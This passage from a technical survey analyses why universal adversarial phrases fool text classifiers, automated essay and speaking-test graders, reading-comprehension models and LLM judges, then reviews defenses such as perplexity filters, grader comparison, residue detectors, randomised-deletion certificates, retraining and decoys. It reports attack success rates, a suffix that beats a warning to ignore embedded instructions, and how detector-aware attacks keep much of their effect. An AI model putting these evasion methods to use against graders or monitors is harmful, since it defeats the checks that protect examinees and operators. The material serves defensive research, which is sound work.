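The search used the models' gradients, not these counts, so the agreement suggests that the models had learned the associations. This could also explain the puzzling success of "championship", which made one model label 98.4% of the "follows" pairs as "neither". A worker might have invented a detail like a championship that the caption doesn't mention.

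The associations also work as attacks without any search. Wallace and colleagues took words with a high PMI for "contradicts" and put them before sentences that did follow. Adding "no" cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 2.3%, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.5%. The "tv" result is better evidence because "no" can change what a sentence means.

### Why few words produce "follows"

Contradictions were much harder to attack, and the words that lowered accuracy on them somewhat pushed the model towards "neither". Adding any of the five strongest words reduced the share of contradictions that one model labeled "follows" from 5.1% to below 3%.

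Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models expect a sentence to follow from the caption if most of its words also appear there. The training data would have taught them this. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the sentences that follow from their caption contain only words from it, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the labels were equally common, about 96% of the sentences that only reuse the caption's words would be labeled "follows".

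An attacker can't use a fixed phrase to exploit word overlap. If four of a sentence's five words occur in the caption, adding a word that doesn't occur there lowers the overlap from 80% to 67%. To raise it, the attacker would need to add words from each caption, so the phrase would no longer be the same for every input.

Nobody has confirmed this explanation for the failed attacks. One could test it by adding a few words from each caption to sentences that contradict it. If the model then often answers "follows", but adding the same number of words from other captions doesn't have this effect, overlap is the likely cause.

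### Where associations explain only part of the effect

In the study of unfair contract clauses, Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on LEGAL-BERT. Adding the eight words with the highest PMI for "fair" to unfair clauses lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 80% to about 76%. Only a tenth of the clauses in this dataset are unfair, and Xu and colleagues worried that PMI would pick very rare words, so they also tried local mutual information, a variant that gives more weight to frequent words. The top eight words by this measure lowered accuracy to about 60%.

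Eight tokens found by gradient search had lowered accuracy to about 13%, so the associated words account for roughly 20 of the 67 points lost. This probably underestimates the effect of associations, because Xu and colleagues took the top eight words without looking for the best combination. A search restricted to the 100 most associated words would give a fairer figure. The attack using associated words is weaker, but it needs only the training data, so it can be used when that data is public and the model isn't.

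### A planted answer that fits the question

In the attacks on reading comprehension, each phrase contained an answer chosen by the attacker, such as "new york" for "where" questions. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the model accepted the answer because it was the right type. To test this, they cut every question down to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". The model then gave the planted answer to 100% of the "who", "when" and "where" questions and to 96% of the "why" questions. With the full questions, the phrases had succeeded less than half the time.

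The model had evidently learned a *shortcut*, a rule that usually gives the right answer without doing the task. When the question says "where", it looks for a place, and the rest of the question only partly protects it from the attack. Replacing the planted answer with another place supports this. With "los angeles" instead of "new york" and the surrounding words unchanged, the attack succeeded on 49.2% of "where" questions, slightly more often than before.

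But type matching can't be the whole explanation. A paragraph about a battle usually contains several dates that could all answer a "when?" question, and the model still selected the planted one every time. Something else about the phrase must make the model more likely to select its answer, which could be the phrase's position at the start of the paragraph or the words around the answer.

Wallace and colleagues therefore checked whether the surrounding words were dataset artifacts. They took the four words on either side of every real answer and computed each word's PMI with the question type. Some words from the attack phrases ranked at the top, such as "because" before answers to "why" questions. Others never occurred near a real answer of that type, including "how" before answers to "who" questions.

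They then built twenty phrases for each question type by surrounding the planted answer with words drawn at random from the ten with the highest PMI. These are the success rates of the best of the twenty, next to those of the planted answer alone and of the phrase found by searching on two copies of the model:

| Type of question | Planted answer alone | With high-PMI words | With words found by search |
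|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

The associated words helped substantially only on "who" questions. Twenty random phrases are a small sample of the possible combinations, so a better arrangement of the same words may exist. But single words were enough to defeat the inference models, and the associated words had no comparable effect here, so associations between single words and question types don't explain this attack.

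### Graders that mostly add up words

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, studied three neural graders of school essays and concluded that they behave as if an essay were an unordered collection of words. If c(w) is the amount that a word w contributes to the score, such a grader would satisfy

F(x + p) ≈ F(x) + c(p₁) + … + c(p_N)

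The gain from the phrase doesn't depend on the essay, so a phrase that works on one essay would work on all of them, with its words in any order.

The best evidence comes from shuffling. Putting an essay's sentences in random order changed the three graders' scores by 10%, 2% and 3%, and shuffling the words had similar effects. In one example, Singla and colleagues kept only the 40% of words that mattered most to each grader and shuffled them. The original essay had scored 25, 16 and 4 out of 30, and the shuffled words scored 26, 15 and 5.

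They also measured how much each word contributed, using integrated gradients. This method changes a blank input into the real essay in small steps and credits each word with its total effect on the score along the way. Words in an attack phrase received three times as much credit as words in a normal essay. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the credits have to add up to the score, so a few added words that raise the score a lot will usually receive a lot of credit, whatever the reason for the rise.

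The formula is also too simple. Adding three words raised the scores of 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the grader and the essay question. A purely additive grader would raise nearly all the scores, except for essays that already had full marks or whose gain disappeared in rounding.

It's less clear why particular words contribute so much. Singla and colleagues attribute this to associations between words and scores in the training essays, but they describe the evidence inconsistently. They write in one place that the attack words have a high association with certain scores, and in another that the most harmful words have the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of association, with the scores they affect most. Many of the words are rare or archaic, so their PMI may be calculated from only a few essays.

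### Wording unlike anything the model learned to judge

Training sets a model's outputs for texts that resemble the training texts. For very different texts, the output is a by-product of that training and could be high, low or average. A search through thousands of strange phrases may find one that happens to produce a high output. Since adding that phrase makes every text strange in the same way, it could raise the output for all of them.

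*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* gives this explanation for inflated scores as an intuition about why a judge that scores single texts is easier to fool than one that compares two. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and its experiment with the order of the two texts concerned a different idea.

In the speaking test, Raina and colleagues found that random phrases as long as the successful one didn't raise the average mark. This rules out the idea that the grader gives higher marks to any strange text, but some strange texts may still get high marks by accident.

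The judge study also attacked UniEval, a model fine-tuned to evaluate summaries. UniEval was much more robust than the general language models, except when it scored fluency. Fine-tuning may have helped by making more kinds of text familiar to it, but this explanation is uncertain because the speaking-test grader was also trained for its specific task and was still easy to fool.

A simpler explanation for the judges is that a language model may well associate praise with high scores, and the phrases that fooled them consisted largely of rare words of praise. To separate the effect of praise from that of rarity, a tester could replace each rare word with a common one of similar meaning. If the score stays high, the praise matters, and if it drops, the unusual wording probably does. A phrase of equally rare words that don't express praise would be a useful control.

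*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes a geometric explanation, but it analyzes only text generation and leaves classification for later work. For graders and judges, the unfamiliar-wording explanation remains a plausible guess.

### When only the exact words work

The suffixes for Jev depend on their wording far more than the phrases of 2019. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether Jev obeys a suffix as an instruction or reacts to it as a pattern of words. They repeated the attack with altered suffixes on the same 264 held-out documents, leaving out cases where an alteration would have changed nothing:

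| Suffix | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| "Question" deleted | 4% |
| Word for the wrong answer replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| Word for the wrong answer deleted | 0% |
| Only the word for the wrong answer kept | 0% |
| All tokens shuffled | 0% |

The averages are low, with two exceptions. Deleting "question" still left 27% of decisions reversed on full scientific papers, and replacing the answer word left 27% reversed on short questions.

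Most of these tests don't separate the two explanations as well as Liu and colleagues imply. An instruction would also stop working if someone shuffled its words, removed the answer it asks for or changed that answer to the correct one. Deleting "question" is more informative, because the word makes no request. The most direct test would be to paraphrase the suffix, because rewording should break a fixed pattern but not an instruction.

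Other results are stronger evidence that the suffixes don't work as instructions. Plain commands to give the wrong answer had no effect on Jev's decisions. The suffixes also reversed more decisions, 155 instead of 122, when the developer's question told Jev to ignore any instructions in the text.

The increase came entirely from five datasets whose suffixes kept the form of the search's starting text, a question asking whether the negative answer is accurate. On those datasets, reversals rose from 80 to 148 of 150 decisions, while on the other four they fell from 42 to 7. Liu and colleagues noticed that the warning contains words such as "question" and "label". On encyclopedia entries, a suffix without the word "question" reversed no decisions under the plain question but all 30 with the warning, apparently because the developer's warning supplied the missing part of the pattern. They suggest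 that the suffix resembles a second question about the answer, and that Jev treats it as evidence about the first.

The sharp drop after small changes may exaggerate how fragile the pattern is. The search stops soon after the average probability of the wrong answer passes 50%. On held-out documents, this probability averaged between 36% and 55%, depending on the dataset. Lowering it by ten points could therefore undo most of the reversals while leaving most of the effect. Reporting the average probability for each altered suffix would show how much of the effect remains.

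The reading comprehension phrases more often still worked when their words were shuffled. Wallace and colleagues kept the planted answer whole and put the words around it in ten random orders. For "where" questions, the success rate fell from 42.9% to an average of 34.8%, and the best order reached 40.8%. For "when" questions, it fell from 39.4% to an average of 21.2%, but the best order still reached 38.0%. Only the phrase for "why" questions lost most of its effect in every order, falling from 31.6% to an average of 1.7% and a best of 6.5%. That phrase includes "because", which probably helps only when it is near the answer. The "where" phrase mostly repeats the question word, so many of its orders are nearly the same.

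### Telling the explanations apart

Association with a label is the explanation that best fits classifiers trained on one labeled dataset, especially if crowdworkers wrote the texts. Type matching fits models that select an answer from a paragraph, and the additive account fits the essay graders that Singla and colleagues tested. Jev's behavior suggests a pattern of particular words in a particular order. For general language models that give scores, the evidence doesn't yet favor either unfamiliar wording or an association with praise.

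A tester with a phrase that works can narrow down the cause by changing it and running the held-out inputs again:

| Change to the phrase | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use other words with a high PMI for the target label | Still works | Association with the label |
| Replace a planted answer with another of the same type | Still works | Type matching |
| Shuffle the words | Still works | Words act separately |
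| Paraphrase it | Still works | The model responds to the meaning |
| Shuffle it, and separately paraphrase it | Fails both times | Exact word pattern |
| Replace rare words with common synonyms | Fails, though shuffling doesn't matter | Unfamiliar wording |

If a paraphrase still works, the tester should check again whether the phrase gives the model a good reason to change its answer. Each new version needs the same controls as the original, since it may work for a different reason.

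Computing PMI requires the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely publish. A tester who has the data and can retrain the model can test the association by retraining on data balanced so that the words in the phrase occur equally often with every label. Deleting examples carelessly can create a new artifact. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in examples with the other two labels.

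If the phrase no longer works on the retrained model, the association is a likely cause, but the phrase may also have depended on details of the old model that any retraining would change. The tester should train another copy on the original data, from a different random start, and check that the phrase still works there.

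## Detecting the phrase and limiting its effect

An operator can try to detect attacked texts before their scores or labels take effect, or can change the model so that a few added words affect its output less. A detector is easier to add to a system already in use because the model doesn't change, but it also flags some texts that haven't been attacked.

### Perplexity filters

Many phrases found by search are odd sequences of rare words. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song and colleagues counted how often the words of one phrase, which Wallace and colleagues had found for film reviews, appeared in the data. Each appeared 14 times on average, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews.

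A language model can measure how odd a text is. For a text x with n tokens, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* uses

perp(x) = −(1/n) · log P(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the language model gives to the text. Strictly, this is the logarithm of the perplexity, but it ranks texts in the same order. The filter flags every text whose value is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean texts.

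*Precision* (P) is the share of flagged texts that really contain an attack, and *recall* (R) is the share of attacked texts that the filter flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score means little without a baseline. Researchers usually test a detector on clean texts and an attacked version of each, so half of the test set is attacked. A program that flags every text has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67.

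Raina and Gales tested a perplexity filter on five datasets in 2022. Even with the best threshold for each dataset, it scored between 0.67 and 0.69, which is almost no detection. Four of the attacks replaced words with synonyms, which should look fairly natural, but the filter did no better on the attack that added three words to speaking-test answers, where it scored 0.68.

A likely reason is that averaging over the whole text dilutes the effect of the phrase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the words of a 79-word answer average 4 on this scale and the six words of a phrase average 9. The whole text then averages 4.4, and ordinary answers may well differ from each other by more than this increase of 0.4. The speaking-test transcripts also contain many recognition errors, so even honest answers look odd. A filter could avoid dilution by scoring every short stretch of a text separately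 and using the highest value, but a long text has more stretches that might look odd by chance.

Perplexity did somewhat better in 2024 at detecting attacks on language models used as judges, with F1 scores from 0.70 to 0.82. The lowest score was for a two-word phrase added to summaries. At the threshold used, the filter caught 98.8% of the attacked summaries but also flagged almost 85% of the clean ones, for a precision of 53.9%. The highest score was for a four-word phrase added to dialogue, with a recall of 85.1% and a precision of 78.5%.

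Even with this result, most flagged texts would be clean in practice, where attacks are presumably much rarer than in the test. A precision of 78.5% in a half-attacked set implies that the filter flags about 23% of clean texts. If 100 of 10,000 texts contain the phrase, the filter catches 85 of them and also flags about 2,300 clean ones. An operator could use such a filter to choose texts for review, but not to justify punishing the people who submitted them.

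### Fluent phrases

A filter that looks for odd wording gives attackers a reason to search for natural wording. Song and colleagues did this with a text generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. The search changes these numbers instead of swapping words. At each step, it generates a phrase, puts it in front of a batch of texts, and uses the gradient to move the numbers in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. If the numbers stray too far from where they started, the generator produces poor English, so the search pulls them back to within a fixed distance. After 1,000 steps from each of 256 random starts, it ranks the phrases by

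accuracy of the classifier + 0.05 · loss under GPT-2

and keeps the one with the lowest value. GPT-2 is a language model, and its loss is low for natural text.

The table compares eight-word phrases from this search with eight-word phrases from the search of Wallace and colleagues, on the same models:

| Texts | Accuracy, no phrase | With a fluent phrase | With the older kind of phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
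| Positive film reviews | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative film reviews | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sentence pairs, "neither" | 86.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 79.8% | 26.8% | 23.0% |

Making the phrase fluent weakened the attack by at most about 11 percentage points. But a fluent phrase has a meaning, so it is more likely to change the correct answer. The phrase for "follows" pairs, for example, describes some women taking a photo. A second sentence that starts with this claim probably no longer follows from the first, so the model may be right to change its label. The results for film reviews are better evidence that fluent phrases fool the model, although the phrase for positive reviews describes an accident and could sound negative.

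Song and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of phrases. The workers found the fluent phrase more natural in 78% of comparisons and the older kind in 11%, and were unsure in the rest. When the phrases were attached to real texts, the figures were 61% and 22%. When workers judged one text at a time, they called 44% of the texts with fluent phrases natural, compared with 23% for the older phrases and 83% for unaltered texts, so a careful reader would still notice many of these attacks.

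A perplexity filter might not detect a fluent phrase. On the sentence pairs, the fluent phrases had a lower average loss under GPT-2 than the original sentences, so adding one could make the filter less likely to flag a text.

### Disagreement between two graders

The six-word phrase for the speaking test raised marks from the BERT grader far more than marks from the grader built on expert features. Raina and colleagues used this difference to detect the attack. If F is the BERT grader and H is the feature-based one, they flag an answer x when

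F(x) − map(H(x)) > β

Here β is a threshold, and "map" rescales the second grader's marks to match the first's, because the two graders give different average marks to honest answers.

They compared this detector with three others. One used perplexity, with a language model adjusted to the candidate's predicted grade, another measured how much the ten copies of the BERT grader disagreed, and the third checked whether the answer was off topic.

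A false alarm could cost an honest candidate the whole test, so they judged the detectors by a score that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F0.5 of 0.82. If the two figures are swapped, F0.5 drops to 0.64, although F1 is 0.72 in both cases.

Disagreement between the two kinds of grader detected the phrase best, with an F0.5 of 0.8. Raina and colleagues don't say what share of the test answers contained the phrase. If half did, flagging every answer would have scored 0.56. Perplexity and disagreement among the ten copies gave reasonable results. The phrase worked on every copy, so the copies tend to make the same mistake. The off-topic check did worst, because an answer with six stray words at the end is still mostly on topic.

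The method needs a second grader that is good enough to trust and different enough not to share the first one's weakness. The feature-based grader meets the first condition, since its marks correlated with the experts' marks as well as the BERT grader's did (0.749 for both).

### A linear detector on the sentence embedding

Raina and Gales looked for signs of an attack inside the model. The first part of a classifier or grader turns the text into a sentence embedding, and the last part turns that embedding into a label or a mark. In a well-trained model, the embeddings of normal texts vary mostly along a few directions, which carry the information the last part needs. An attack has to move the embedding along these directions to change the output. They suspected that the attack would also leave traces along the other directions, which they called *residue*.

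Their detector is a linear classifier that estimates the probability of an attack:

P(attack | x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

where h(x) is the sentence embedding, w is a list of weights, b is a number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. It has only 769 parameters. The training data consists of normal texts and an attacked version of each.

To check the explanation, they ranked the embedding's directions by how much normal texts vary along them, then kept only five neighboring directions at a time. As the residue idea predicts, on tweets the classifier needed the first few directions, while the detector worked best with the group just after them.

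The table gives F1 scores for the residue detector and two others. One replaces rare words with common ones and checks how much the prediction changes. The other measures how uncertain the model is.

| Texts | Attack | Residue | Replacing rare words | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Replaced words | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Tweets | Replaced words | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| News items | Replaced words | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
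| Encyclopedia entries | Replaced words | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Speaking test | Added words | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The 0.99 for added words is less impressive than it looks, because the attack adds the same three words to every answer. The detector learned from answers with this phrase and then had to recognise it in other answers. A program that searches for those three words would have done at least as well.

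In a second experiment, which is a much better test, Raina and Gales trained the detector on tweets with six replaced words and tested it on tweets with three added words. It scored 0.81, close to its 0.84 on replacements, so the two kinds of attack seem to leave similar traces. This suggests that the detector can detect a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, at least on the same model and the same kind of text.

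The detector still has to be trained on attacked examples of some kind, so the operator has to run an attack first. Raina and Gales point out that this takes computation, and that creating strong attacks carries a small risk because they might get past detectors that companies already use. The detector also needs the model's embeddings, which aren't available to someone who can see only a commercial model's outputs.

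### Attackers who know the detector

In the tests so far, the attackers did not know about the detectors. Both groups of researchers repeated their searches, this time requiring the attack to escape detection. In the speaking test, the original six-word phrase had raised the mean mark from 3.49 to 4.33. A phrase that evaded the perplexity filter still raised it to 4.22, and one that evaded the comparison of graders raised it to 4.15. When three added words had to evade the residue detector, the gain fell from 0.51 to 0.23 points.

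| Detector | Gain, attacker unaware | Gain, attacker aware | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.84 | 0.73 | 87% |
| Disagreement between graders | 0.84 | 0.66 | 79% |
| Residue | 0.51 | 0.23 | 45% |

Having to avoid the residue detector lowered the attacks' fooling rate the most. The comparison between detectors isn't exact, because the phrases had different lengths and each detector's threshold allowed a different number of false alarms. Attacks that replaced words lost more of their fooling rate than the added phrases did. On the four classifiers, the replacement attacks kept only 25% to 30% of their fooling rate when they had to avoid the residue detector.

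These figures come from fairly simple searches, and a more thorough one might find stronger phrases that escape detection. An operator can respond by lowering the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or by combining detectors. To escape the combined detectors, a phrase would have to look natural, move both graders by similar amounts and leave little residue. Raina and colleagues suggest combining detectors but give no results for it.

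### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit could have changed the model's label for a particular text. It doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so knowing about the defense doesn't help the attacker get around it. For added phrases, the limit has to count insertions as edits. Many older certificates for text cover only replaced words, so they don't apply if the attacker adds even one word.

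*Randomised deletion* provides such a certificate. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the method for detecting malicious software, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to texts and to any number of labels.

1. Make a copy of the text in which each word has a probability p, often 90%, of being absent.
2. Have the classifier label this shortened copy.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and answer with the most frequent label.

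The classifier first has to train on shortened texts, or it would handle them badly.

Suppose an attacker adds N words. All of them disappear from a copy with probability pᴺ, leaving only words from the original text. With p = 0.9 and a three-word phrase, this happens in 73% of the copies, so the phrase can influence at most 27% of the votes.

Let m be the winning label's lead, meaning its share of the votes minus the runner-up's share. If the phrase changed the label, the winning label had no lead among the copies without any phrase words. Its whole lead must come from the other copies, which make up 1 − pᴺ of the total. An added phrase of N words therefore can't have changed the label if

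m > 1 − pᴺ

For six words and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.47. If the winning label has 75% of the votes and the runner-up 25%, the lead is 0.50, so no phrase of six words or fewer can have caused the label.

A certificate against any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements needs twice the lead, 2(1 − pᴺ). With p = 0.9, six edits require a lead of 0.94. Seven would require a lead above 1, which is impossible, so this setting can certify at most six edits. Removing more words raises the limit but leaves less text for classification.

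These are the results for CERT-ED. At least half of the test texts have a certificate for the number of edits in the last column.

| Texts | Average words | Share of words removed | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items (topic) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Emails (spam or not) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
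| News (reliable or not), LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| News (reliable or not), SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The attacks described earlier needed about three words for film reviews and news topics and used six in the speaking test. The certificates for emails and unreliable news cover such phrases with almost no loss of accuracy, while those for film reviews and news topics do not quite cover them. A tenth of an email is usually enough to recognise spam, but the opinion in a review may depend on a single adjective or a "not".

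The guarantee is stronger than the table suggests when an attacker only adds words, because it then needs only half the lead. A film review certified for two edits has a lead of at least 0.38, so adding a phrase of up to four words cannot change its classification. An email certified for six edits has a lead of at least 0.94, which is enough to protect against up to 26 added words. That would cover many of the suffixes for Jev, which have 10 to 27 tokens.

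The certificate applies to the text the operator receives, and an added phrase can reduce the lead without changing the label. An operator who accepts only certified labels will therefore set aside some attacked texts whose labels are right, as well as clean texts with a narrow lead. The operator also has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the certificates are not certain to hold. Huang and colleagues use 4,000 copies, and their certificates hold with 95% confidence.

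A defense with a weaker guarantee can do better against an actual attack. When an attacker searched separately for words to insert into each film review, accuracy fell to 28.1% for the ordinary model and 71.1% for CERT-ED. RanMASK, an older method that hides words behind a marker instead of removing them, had an accuracy of 81.9%, although its guarantee covers only replaced words, not inserted ones. The attacks sent more queries to CERT-ED, which may explain part of the difference.

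Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) removes more words from longer texts. One version of the method raised the average number of certified edits from 5.0 to 12.4 for emails, with an accuracy of 96.9%. For unreliable news, the average rose from 4.9 to 10.7, but accuracy fell to 95.1%, four points below the ordinary model. The average stayed below 3 for film reviews and below 1 for Yelp reviews, which the model had to sort into five ratings. Accuracy on the Yelp reviews fell from 69.3% to about 57%.

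### Limits on how fast the score can change

Another kind of certificate needs only a single run of the model and no random copies. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, calculate a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, that limits how much one edit can change the gap between the scores of two labels. If g(x) is the gap between the predicted label and another label, then

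|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G · E(x, x′)

where E is the edit count. Closing a gap of g takes at least g/G edits. If the gap is 2.5 and G is 1, no two edits can change the label.

Here, though, each edit changes a single character rather than a whole word. Their best model was 74.8% accurate at classifying news by topic. For 38.8% of items, it was both correct and certified against one character edit, and for 13.9%, it was correct and certified against two. Adding "green table Tuesday" takes 20 character edits, so these certificates don't yet protect against phrases.

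The loss of accuracy comes from forcing G to be small. On film reviews, one model without this restriction was 87.2% accurate, but its G was about 129 and none of its predictions could be certified. Forcing G down to 1 reduced accuracy to 66.6%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used networks with a single convolutional layer, which are far simpler than modern language models. Their method doesn't cover transformers, because a standard transformer has no finite G.

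### The cost of a certificate

Running a large model thousands of times per text often takes too much computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of these runs with a test that needs little computation and is calibrated on a sample of ordinary inputs. In an experiment on images, this reduced the number of runs per image from 2,000 to 51, with 50 used to choose the label and one for the certificate. The share of images with a certificate fell from 70% to 56%.

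The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. With the setting used, at most 5% of inputs on average are approved even though an attack has changed their label. This average covers all inputs, so the rate could be higher for a particular label or type of text. That may be acceptable for spam filtering, but it is not an adequate answer to a candidate who loses a place to someone who cheated.

### Training on attacked texts

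An operator who knows a successful phrase can add it to training texts while keeping their correct labels, then retrain the model on them. This often works well against the same kind of attack. For instance, the judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained accepted almost none of the empty openings that had fooled other judges.

Retraining on one attack may not protect a model against others. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models trained this way were less robust to attacks they hadn't seen. Wang and Bansal's reading model, described earlier, resisted misleading sentences at the end of a paragraph, where it had seen them in training, but not at the start. This is a serious limit for universal phrases, because a new search usually finds another one. After retraining, a tester should therefore search again, not just retry the old phrase. Retraining large judges is also expensive, and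 *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* warns that it can make them worse at judging.

### Decoy phrases

*DARCY*, which *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) introduces, gives the attacker something to find. The operator chooses a few decoy words for each label L and adds them to training texts that have other labels. The model then trains on the normal texts and on these altered texts, now labeled L:

total loss = loss on normal texts + γ · loss on texts with decoys

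The number γ sets how strongly the model learns the decoys. Learning them makes the decoys an easy way to push any text towards L, so an attacker who follows the gradient is likely to find them or something similar. A second classifier takes the output of the model's last layer and estimates whether the text contains such a phrase. It can also react to other words that have a similar effect to the decoys, which a search for the exact decoys would miss.

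The defense deliberately gives the model a weakness and relies on the detector to catch attacks that exploit it. It also assumes that the attacker searches on the protected model. A phrase found on a surrogate without decoys may push the model towards L without using the decoys. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presents an attack adapted to the defense, which searches for phrases that the detector does not distinguish from normal text.

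### Choosing a defense for graders, classifiers and judges

For a grader, the best-supported choice is to compare its marks with those of a second grader of a different design and send large disagreements to a human examiner. An attacker who knows about the comparison keeps most of the gain in marks, so a residue detector is worth adding if the operator can see the embeddings. The certificates above apply to labels, not marks. Because a universal phrase is the same in every answer, an operator can also search for unusual word sequences shared by several candidates' answers. This check needs no model, but it can't catch the first person who uses a phrase.

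Randomised deletion suits a classifier if its texts are long and the evidence for the label is spread throughout, as with spam. The operator must be able to retrain the model and run it thousands of times per text. For short texts, or labels that depend on a few words, a residue detector takes less compute and doesn't reduce accuracy on the texts it doesn't flag.

A judge is harder to protect because deleting or paraphrasing parts of an answer changes its fluency and style, which the judge may have to assess. Comparing answers in pairs reduced the effect of short phrases in the 2024 study, and a perplexity filter can flag some texts for review. A second, unrelated judge may be more useful. The four-word phrase for dialogue raised scores from FlanT5-xl but lowered those from GPT-3.5, so comparing the two would have exposed it. A phrase that works on both judges would escape this check, so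 an operator should search for one before relying on the comparison.
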